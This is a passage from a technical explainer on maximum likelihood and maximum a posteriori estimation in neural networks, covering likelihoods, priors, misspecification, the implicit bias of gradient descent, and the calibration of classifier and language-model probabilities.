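# Maximum likelihood and maximum a posteriori estimation in neural networks, and what each lets one claim about probability

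## The probability model behind a training loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as θ. Training starts from arbitrary values of θ and changes them step by step to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation are two ways to interpret what this procedure searches for. Under MLE, it searches for the θ that makes the training examples most probable. Under MAP estimation, it searches for the θ that is most probable given the examples and a prior distribution over θ, which is set before anyone sees the examples. Both ideas are older than neural networks; the statistician Ronald Fisher developed maximum likelihood in the early twentieth century. Textbooks usually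 call MLE frequentist and MAP Bayesian, after two schools of statistics that disagree about what a probability is.

Neither account makes sense until the network assigns probabilities to data, and a network's raw output is only a list of numbers.

### From scores to probabilities

Take a network that sorts images into K classes. For an input x, its last layer computes one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and these can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

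$$p(y = k \mid x, \theta) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model applies the same function to many more classes, which are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and x is the text so far. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

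For regression, where the output is a quantity such as a temperature, the usual choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve, centred on the network's output $f_\theta(x)$:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y - f_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the simplest version, the modeller sets the width σ to a constant, so the bell curve is equally wide for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

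Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that these two distributions correspond to the two most common training losses, softmax to cross-entropy and the Gaussian to squared error. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. In the example above, it is about 0.41 if the first class was correct and 2.41 if the third was.

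A model is calibrated if, for example, the classes it gives a probability of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time. Softmax does not guarantee calibration, so one has to check it against outcomes.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior

Now fix a dataset D of n pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. If the outputs are independent of one another once θ and the inputs are given, the probability of the whole dataset is a product:

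$$p(D \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they hold the data fixed and let θ vary. It ranks settings of θ by how probable each makes the data. It is not a probability distribution over θ and in general does not integrate to one.

To get a distribution over θ one has to put one in. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a distribution chosen before the data arrive. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, uses a broad Gaussian centred on zero, on the grounds that nobody has much idea beforehand what the individual weights should be; at most the prior can express something general, such as a preference for smooth functions. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood:

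$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Bayes' rule follows from writing the joint probability of D and θ in two ways and dividing. The left-hand side is the posterior, and the denominator, called the evidence, makes the posterior integrate to one. For a neural network, computing the evidence is infeasible because, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, it requires integrating over every possible configuration of the parameters.

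What people usually want is a prediction for a new input $x^*$. The posterior predictive distribution gives one by averaging:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Each setting of θ gives a prediction, which is weighted by the posterior. Blundell and colleagues describe the weighted average as an ensemble of uncountably many networks, which is intractable for networks of any practical size. Approximate methods sample a finite number of settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions.

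The plug-in prediction, $p(y^* \mid x^*, \hat\theta)$, takes less compute than the integral because it treats one estimate $\hat\theta$ as if it were the truth. Bishop points out that if the posterior has one sharp peak, nearly all the weight in the integral sits near that peak, so plugging in the peak gives almost the same answer. In that case, ordinary training approximates the Bayesian calculation. But the condition is doubtful for real networks, because Bishop adds that their posteriors will typically have many local maxima.

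### What a probability of θ could mean

So far this is algebra, and both schools accept it. They part over whether $p(\theta)$ refers to anything.

Frequentists define the probability of an event as the share of times it occurs in a long run of repetitions. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives the example of an experimenter who times a falling feather to estimate g, the strength of gravity. The timings vary from drop to drop, so a frequentist can assign them probabilities. But g is an unknown constant, the same in every drop, so a frequentist doesn't speak of "the probability that g lies between 9.7 and 9.9".

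A frequentist can make probability statements about the method. The lecture notes *Schools of thought for statistical inference* say that an algorithm's sampling distribution, meaning the spread of its answers over repeated datasets, certifies the algorithm. A frequentist can therefore say that a procedure lands within a certain distance of the true θ in 95% of repetitions, but not that θ has a 95% probability of lying within that distance of a particular estimate.

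On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief given the evidence, and any unknown can have one. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a series on validating AI methods in physics, explicitly includes single events and "fixed but unknown constants" in its definition, with the mass of the W boson as its example. The distribution describes what someone knows about the mass, which does not itself fluctuate. The same applies to a network's parameters, although textbooks often summarise the Bayesian position as "θ is a random variable", which sounds as though the parameters fluctuate.

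A trained network's weights are known exactly. The uncertainty is about θ, the setting of the weights that describes the process behind the data, if the network can represent that process. The trained weights are one estimate of θ.

A probability defined as a frequency needs a class of repetitions, and a single event belongs to many classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is counted among males or among non-smokers. Richard von Mises, who built the first rigorous frequency theory, held that "probability of death" means nothing for one person. Defining probability as a degree of belief avoids this difficulty, but then the probability depends on whose belief it is. In the most permissive version, a rational person need only obey the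 probability axioms and update by Bayes' rule, so two people with the same data and different priors can reach different posteriors without either making a mistake.

The fit between these readings and the two schools of statistics is "far from exact", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014). A statistician who refuses to assign probabilities to hypotheses can still read the probability of an *event* as a degree of belief. The dispute also continues. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability, even that of a fair die, is the output of some prediction method and depends on how that method simplifies the situation.

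### Two things called a posterior

The claim that ordinary classifiers output posterior probabilities is common in the machine-learning literature. It is correct under certain conditions, and it does not involve a distribution over θ.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave a short proof of it. Let the training target d for a class be 1 if the input belongs to that class and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the network's output for that class. At any given x, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

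$$E[(f(x) - d)^2 \mid x] = (f(x) - E[d \mid x])^2 + \mathrm{var}(d \mid x)$$

The network affects only the first part, which is smallest when f(x) equals $E[d \mid x]$. Because d is always 0 or 1, its average given x is the probability that it is 1 given x, so the best possible output is $p(\text{class} \mid x)$. The same holds for cross-entropy. Richard and Lippmann require that the network be flexible enough, that the data be plentiful enough, and that the classes appear in training in their true proportions.

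This probability is called a "posterior" because Bayes' rule links it to the overall frequency of the class, which in this setting is the "prior". Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients outputs 0.9 for "ill", which is odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where only 1% of patients are ill, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 0.08. This is a Bayesian update in the sense that it uses Bayes' rule, but a frequentist can accept it because illness varies from patient to patient and so has a frequency.

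The posterior over parameters, $p(\theta \mid D)$, is a distribution over every possible setting of the network's weights. Ordinary training never produces it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls a distribution over weights the defining characteristic of a Bayesian neural network.

The distinction matters in practice because the two posteriors represent different uncertainty. An output of 0.99 from an ordinary classifier is $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$, a probability conditional on one setting of θ. Other settings might fit the training data just as well and give 0.6 for the same input, but the 0.99 does not account for them. Researchers call this missing uncertainty epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that more data could reduce it.

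### Three tests out of three

A case with a single parameter shows all these quantities at once. A system takes three tests and passes all of them. Let θ be its pass rate, a number between 0 and 1, and assume the tests are independent given θ. The likelihood is

$$p(D \mid \theta) = \theta^3$$

which rises all the way to θ = 1. The MLE is therefore 1, in line with the general result that k successes in n trials give an MLE of k/n. Plugged in, it predicts that the system will never fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on statistics has the right caution for this: the MLE is the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, which differs from the hypothesis that is most probable given the data.

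For the second kind of statement one needs a prior. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and Beta(2,2) is a gentle hump, highest at one half and zero at both ends. Multiplying by the likelihood gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto \theta^3 \cdot \theta(1-\theta) = \theta^4(1-\theta)$$

which is a Beta(5,2) distribution. Setting the derivative $4\theta^3 - 5\theta^4$ to zero puts its peak at θ = 4/5, so the MAP estimate is 0.8. Its mean is 5/(5+2) = 5/7, about 0.71, lower than the peak because the curve has a long tail towards low pass rates. The mean is also the posterior predictive probability that the next test is a pass, since averaging the prediction θ over the posterior is the same as taking the mean.

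| Prediction | MLE plugged in (θ = 1) | MAP plugged in (θ = 0.8) | Averaged over Beta(5,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next test passes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Next 2 all pass | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Next 10 all pass | 1 | 0.11 | 0.125 |

The last column averages over possible pass rates rather than using a single one. A system with θ = 5/7 exactly would pass two tests in a row 51% of the time, against 54% in the table, and ten in a row only about 3% of the time. The average gives some weight to the possibility that the system is very good, and that possibility accounts for most of the probability of a long run of passes.

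The full posterior also gives the probability that the system's pass rate is below one half, which is 7/64, or about 11%. A frequentist would not assign a probability to that claim, but would say instead that if the pass rate were one half, three passes out of three would occur with probability 1/8.

The 11% depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, which favours no pass rate over any other, the posterior is Beta(4,1) and the figure drops to 1/16, or about 6%. The posterior mean is then 4/5, as Laplace's rule of succession gives for three successes in three trials. This mean equals the MAP estimate above only by coincidence. The MAP estimate under the uniform prior is 1, the same as the MLE.

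This brings back the usual pairing, in which MLE is the frequentist method and MAP the Bayesian one. The argument for it is that MAP needs a prior over θ, and only the degree-of-belief reading of probability obviously gives that prior a meaning. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) follows the convention and introduces MAP as a common point estimate within Bayesian estimation.

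But this pairing is open to question, because both methods return a single θ. In the example they return 1 and 0.8, and neither number includes the 11%. Hertzmann, Fleet and Brubaker (2015) write in their course notes that parameter estimation, in which they include MAP, "is not justified by Bayesian probability theory". A frequentist can also take the MAP formula, ignore its derivation, and ask how often its estimates fall near the true θ.

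## Maximum likelihood: parameters as fixed unknowns

Maximum likelihood estimation maximises a product of n probabilities, one for each training pair, and long products are awkward to work with: a thousand probabilities of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the same θ maximises both. A minus sign then turns maximising into minimising, and dividing by n gives an average:

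$$\hat\theta_{\text{MLE}} = \arg\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

For a softmax classifier, each term of the negative log-likelihood is the log loss on one example, so the usual classification loss, the average over n examples, is the negative log-likelihood divided by n.

For regression with the Gaussian model, each term becomes

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta) = \frac{(y - f_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

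If σ is constant, the second part does not depend on θ and the first is the squared error times a constant. Minimising squared error is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, assuming Gaussian noise of the same width everywhere. Other assumptions about the noise give other losses. For example, a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, gives the absolute error, so outliers affect the fit less.

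The modeller can also estimate σ from the data. Maximizing the likelihood over σ gives σ² equal to the average squared error on the training set. But if the network passes exactly through every training point, that average is zero. The likelihood then grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so it has no maximum. Classification has a similar problem, discussed below.

### The distance that log loss measures

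Let g(y | x) be the true probability of each label y for an input x, that is, the process behind the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's distribution p is from g. For a single input,

$$D_{KL}(g \,\|\, p) = \sum_y g(y) \log \frac{g(y)}{p(y)}$$

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, includes a short proof that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction shows what it has to do with training:

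$$\underbrace{-\sum_y g(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{expected log loss}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y g(y) \log g(y)}_{\text{entropy of } g} + D_{KL}(g \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy term does not contain θ, so any θ that minimises the expected log loss also minimises the KL divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. Suppose a label is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its expected log loss is 0.765. The entropy, 0.611, is the lowest expected loss any model could achieve here, and the remaining 0.154 is the KL divergence.

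The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping g and p in this example changes it to 0.116. In the order that log loss uses, the penalty is largest when the model gives a low probability to something that happens often, and it is infinite when the model gives zero probability to something that happens. The order makes no difference for two bell curves of equal width σ. In the Stanford notes, the divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which is proportional to squared error.

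### Training loss and population loss

The expected loss above is an average over the whole process that generates the data, often called the population. Training has only n examples from it. There are therefore two losses:

$$\hat L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta), \qquad L(\theta) = E\left[-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right]$$

Maximum likelihood minimises the training loss $\hat L$, but the statement about the data's distribution is about the population loss $L$. For one θ chosen in advance, the law of large numbers implies that $\hat L(\theta)$ converges to $L(\theta)$ as n grows. But training uses the examples to choose θ, and a flexible network can reach a low loss on those n examples partly by fitting accidents in them.

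Aitchison (2024) describes the extreme case in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*. If each input occurs once in the training set, the dataset contains only one of the labels it might have had. The training loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to every training label. If the input above, whose label is A 70% of the time, appears in the training set with label A, a network that gives A probability 0.999 has a training loss of 0.001 on that example. Its population loss on that input is 2.07, against 0.611 for a network that gives A probability 0.7. Aitchison's argument is about repeated passes over a finite dataset, and he exempts training that uses each example only once.

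### What stays fixed and what varies

A frequentist treats θ as fixed and the dataset as random. The estimate is random too, because a new dataset from the same process would give a different estimate.

The system that passed three tests out of three shows how large this variation can be. If its true pass rate is 0.8, then over many repetitions of the three-test experiment, the maximum likelihood estimate would be 1 in 51% of them, two thirds in 38%, one third in 10% and zero in 1%. The estimates average 0.8, although three tests cannot produce an estimate of exactly 0.8. A frequentist can calculate this distribution for any assumed pass rate and use such distributions to construct confidence intervals. For a large network, the matching experiment would be to collect a new training set and train again many times, which hardly anyone can afford. Retraining on the same data with a new random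 seed is cheaper, but it measures only the variation from the training procedure, not from the data.

A likelihood cannot be read as the probability that θ is right. After the same three tests, all passed, θ = 1 has a likelihood of 1, which would mean that three tests had proved the system perfect. θ = 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.729, so the two "probabilities" would add up to more than one. A correct model can also have a tiny likelihood. A model that gives each flip of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 is exactly right, but it gives any particular sequence of 1,000 flips a likelihood of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

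Likelihoods are useful for comparing parameter values. Three passes are about twice as probable if θ = 1 as if θ = 0.8, and that ratio is a valid measure of how strongly the data support the first value over the second.

### When no setting is right

All of this assumes that a true θ exists. For data as complicated as images or text, the model is normally misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The result then can't be interpreted as an estimate of a true θ, so it needs another interpretation.

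When the model is misspecified, let θ* be the parameter setting whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the data's. The Stanford notes show that, if θ* is unique and some regularity conditions hold, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to it as n grows. They credit the rigorous version to the econometrician Halbert White in 1982. Statisticians often call θ* the pseudo-true parameter. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, explains that the goal becomes finding the best approximation to the truth rather than the truth itself.

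The best-fitting parameter value can still describe the data poorly. Suppose a system faces two kinds of task in equal numbers and passes 90% of one kind and 30% of the other, but the model has a single pass rate for all tasks. The best-fitting rate is 0.6. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.6, and its spread over repeated datasets shrinks towards zero, so the analyst becomes very sure of a rate that is wrong for every individual task.

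This θ* also depends on the mix of inputs. If 80% of the tasks were of the easier kind, the best-fitting rate would be 0.78. In a correctly specified model, the true parameter gives the right probabilities for each kind of task whatever the mix. A misspecified model's best parameter is specific to one population, so deploying the model on another changes which parameter would be best.

Misspecification also spoils the textbook formula for the spread of the estimate. For a single parameter, let z be the derivative of log p with respect to θ, and z′ the derivative of z. The Stanford notes derive

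$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*) \to N\left(0, \; \frac{\mathrm{Var}_g[z]}{E_g[z']^2}\right)$$

where g is the real process. If the model is correct, $\mathrm{Var}_g[z]$ equals $-E_g[z']$ and the fraction simplifies to the usual formula. If it is wrong, the two generally differ. The notes' example fits an exponential distribution, the standard simple model of waiting times, to data from something else. The correct standard error turns out to be the usual one multiplied by the data's standard deviation over its mean. If the waiting times have a standard deviation of twice their mean, an analyst who trusts the exponential model will report half the real uncertainty.

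### Many settings that fit equally well

The convergence result requires a unique θ*, which neural networks don't have. Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless because it doesn't affect the network's predictions. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes θ but not the network's function, and a single layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. With ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged. The only consequence is that an individual weight has no unique true value.

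Different weights can maximize the likelihood and still give different predictions on new inputs. Take a linear model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and one training example with x = (1, 1) and y = 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly and so maximizes the likelihood, including (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (100, −98). Given the input (1, 0), these four pairs predict 1, 2, 0 and 100.

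Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, observe that deep networks also have many global minima of the training loss, most of which would do badly on new data. Which minimum training reaches depends on the algorithm. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and in the two-weight example that direction is always along (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), it stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. For least squares in general, gradient descent started from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. This preference comes from the starting point and the update rule, not from the likelihood.

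### No finite maximum

In classification, there may be no parameter setting that maximizes the likelihood. Take a model with one weight w, where the probability of the label y = +1 is $1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and two training examples: x = +1 with label +1, and x = −1 with label −1. Both correct labels get the same probability, $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which always increases with w.

| w | Probability of each correct label | Log loss per example |
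|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

Every increase in w improves the fit, so no finite w is the maximum likelihood estimate. The same problem arose in the three-out-of-three example, but there the estimate was a pass rate of exactly 1, and no finite weight makes a logistic function output 1.

Adding a contradictory third example, with x = +1 and label −1, removes the problem. The likelihood then peaks at w = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where the model assigns probability 2/3 to the label +1 at x = +1.

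In general, the maximum likelihood estimate for logistic regression exists if and only if the data overlap, meaning that every linear rule gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018), which credits this rule to Albert and Anderson, examines how often the estimate exists when there are many features. If the features are Gaussian and the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to them, then in large samples the estimate almost certainly exists below one feature for every two examples and almost certainly doesn't above that ratio. So a linear model with enough features can perfectly separate labels that are pure noise. When 90% of the labels are the same, the theoretical threshold drops to 0.255 features per example. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the estimate existed in every run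 below a ratio of 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

These thresholds are for linear models, but deep image classifiers routinely reach 100% training accuracy, even on random labels. In language-model pretraining, by contrast, the same short stretch of text occurs in the data with different continuations, and no setting of the weights can give all of them probability 1.

### Where gradient descent heads instead

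If there is no maximum to reach, training still has to go somewhere. Soudry and colleagues worked out where for linear classifiers on separable data. Their proof starts from any weight vector that separates the classes. Its inner product with the gradient of the loss is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is not zero at any finite weights and gradient descent never settles. The weights grow to infinity as the loss goes to zero. But their *direction* settles, and since the sign of the output depends only on direction, so do the classifications. At step t,

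$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t and for almost all datasets stays bounded. The vector $\hat w$ is the smallest one that satisfies $y_i \, \hat w^\top x_i \ge 1$ for every training example. Its direction gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The support vector machine, an older classifier, computes the same boundary on purpose.

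This happens because the log loss has an exponential tail. Once the weights are large, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its score in favour of the correct label. An example with $m = 10$ contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with $m = 20$, so the examples closest to the boundary almost entirely determine how the weights change.

The training loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the weights' direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t. In the one-weight example, with a step size of one half on the summed loss, reaching w = 10 takes about 22,000 steps and reaching w = 20 takes about 485 million.

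The growing weights have a cost, which Soudry and colleagues show on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the training data) they measured the following:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |
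| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |

The network made fewer mistakes on held-out images while its log loss on them more than doubled, because it became far more confident in the mistakes that remained. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and advise using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That is reasonable advice for someone who needs only the top label, but the model did get worse for someone who wants to use its probabilities.

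Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a strong form of this. They assume that the logistic model is correct, with a true parameter that leaves noise in the labels, and that there are at least as many effective parameters as examples. The training data are then separable even though the population is not. If gradient descent runs to its limit, the population log loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. If it stops at the right moment, the probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. The right moment depends on the unknown true parameter, so the result guarantees that a good stopping time exists but doesn't show how to find it. In this setting, pushing the likelihood as high as possible leads away from the truth, even though the model is correct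 and has a fixed true parameter.

Later work extends the original theorem to deep networks, with weaker conclusions. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, as in ReLU networks without bias terms. Once the network fits its training data, the weights again grow without limit, and any direction they approach satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A point can satisfy these conditions without being the maximum, just as a function's slope can be zero away from its peak. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to networks with residual connections, which most modern architectures use. This extension applies only once the training loss is very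 small.

The classifier that training approaches also depends on the optimiser. Most large networks are trained with relatives of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that for small ε Adam first approaches the separator with the largest margin relative to its single largest weight, and approaches the ordinary maximum-margin separator only much later. In their experiments on synthetic data with the smallest ε, about 83% of the gap between the two separators remained after Adam's updates had become almost identical in direction to those of plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole weight matrices, in its idealised form favours a margin that depends on the matrix's largest singular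 value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon stops favouring that margin. All of these methods drive the same training loss towards zero on the same data, so the likelihood gives no grounds for choosing between the classifiers they approach.

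## What a network's output probability claims

Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The image either shows a cat or it doesn't, so that one image can't confirm or refute the 0.9. Calibration is a claim about many images. If the classifier is calibrated, its top class is correct on 90% of the images where that class gets a probability of 0.9, and likewise for every other probability.

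In symbols, let c be the vector of class probabilities that the network outputs for an input and $k^*$ the class with the highest one. Then the requirement is

$$P(y = k^* \mid c_{k^*} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

This version, confidence calibration, covers only the top class. Full calibration demands the same of all the class probabilities at once.

The P on the left is a frequency over some population of inputs. Calibration is therefore a property of a network and a population together, and a network can lose it when the population changes, even though its weights stay the same.

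### The forecaster who always says 30%

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the equivalent example of a language model that attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time.

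Now suppose the air pressure is low on a quarter of days. It rains on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others, so the overall rate is still 30%. A second forecaster reads the barometer and says 90% or 10%. A third also reads it but exaggerates, saying 99% or 1%.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
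| 99% or 1% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

Calibration error here means the expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure. Forecasts are grouped into bins, and ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. AUROC is the chance that a random rainy day had a higher forecast than a random dry one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so exaggerating them leaves it unchanged.

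The third forecaster is the only miscalibrated one of the three, yet it beats the first on every other measure. So a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are useful. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel out.

The first two forecasters are both calibrated, but on a low-pressure morning one says 30% and the other says 90%. Both forecasts are correct as claims about frequencies, because it rains on 30% of all days and on 90% of low-pressure days. Calibration therefore can't settle what the probability of rain is *today*, which is the reference-class difficulty from the first section.

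### Why log loss rewards the true frequency

The previous section showed that expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data. So if a network must give the same output p to a group of cases, and an event occurs in them with frequency q, its average loss on them is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is also proper, but the average absolute error is not. When q = 0.7, the average absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster would minimize it by reporting 100% instead of 70%.

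A proper rule also rewards telling cases apart, which is why the barometer reader's log loss is about half that of the constant forecaster.

This holds for the population loss. On a finite training set, as the previous section showed, a classifier can often lower the loss further by making its probabilities ever more extreme.

Image classifiers were the best-known case of overconfidence. As *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) recounts, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks systematically gave too much probability to predictions that turned out wrong. Many later studies confirmed this, and some found that calibration worsened when the test images differed from the training images. The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax. The constant is chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data, which is maximum likelihood estimation of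 a single parameter. Averaging the predictions of several networks also tends to help.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports a 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that architecture matters more than size for calibration, and that recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* later tested newer image models and found them underconfident on data like their training data, but better calibrated under distribution shift. The review also cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with few parameters and a large dataset, so memorising the training set can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence.

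*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple reason why only some classifiers are badly calibrated. People who train classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out log loss rises, as in the previous section's CIFAR-10 run. People who pretrain language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises.

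### How text continues

Pretraining a language model minimises the log loss on the tokens that came next in a large corpus. This rewards the model for giving each token a probability that matches how often that token follows the same preceding text in the training distribution.

Truth affects a language model's probabilities only through what people write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the training objective has no term for truth, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on tokens and still give a high probability to a false statement that is a plausible continuation. If 60% of the texts that name the capital of some country give the same wrong name, the calibrated probability of that name is 0.6.

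The two kinds of probability can differ even for text without mistakes. Take the prompt "This coin lands heads 70% of the time. Which side will come up?" Nearly everyone who answers will write "heads" because that is the best guess. A good model of the text might give "heads" 0.95, although the coin's probability of landing heads is 0.7. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes three targets that are easy to confuse in such a prompt: the distribution of text, the best response, and the distribution of events in the world. It argues that the sound way to get the probability of an event, unless someone trains a separate estimator, is to have the model state it in its output, where "70%" can be the most likely text.

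Reading a model's confidence from its output probabilities also requires deciding which tokens to count. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a philosophy paper, uses the example of asking a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One could take the model's confidence that he did to be the probability of the token "Yes", or the total probability of "Yes" and its synonyms. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", and one has to decide whether to ignore it. The paper concludes that output probabilities don't supply a principle linking them to degrees of belief, so the principle has to come from somewhere else.

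In some settings, though, how often a continuation appears in text nearly matches how often it is true. Correct answers usually follow exam questions in text, which is presumably why a pretrained model's probabilities for the letters A to D on a multiple-choice question are often close to the rate at which those letters are right.

### From tokens to meanings

Most answers are longer than one letter. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and nothing in next-token training refers to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether pretrained models are still calibrated over meanings.

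Their definition uses a function B that maps each possible response to a class, such as "Paris" or "Rome". The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in it. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most probable class, and the model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, that class is correct 70% of the time.

The first of the theory's three steps is a theorem about adjusting a model's probabilities. For example, if a model is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them, multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.64, then rescaling so that everything sums to one, turns 0.7 into 0.6. If the rest of the probability is on a single alternative, this lowers the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on the classes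 of B if and only if no adjustment of this type, with the multiplier depending on the confidence, can lower its expected log loss.

A second theorem implies that, for log loss, an average calibration error of ε leaves at least 2ε² of loss that an adjustment could remove. An error of 0.1 leaves at least 0.02 per question, while an error of 0.01 might leave as little as 0.0002, so correcting small errors may reduce the loss very little.

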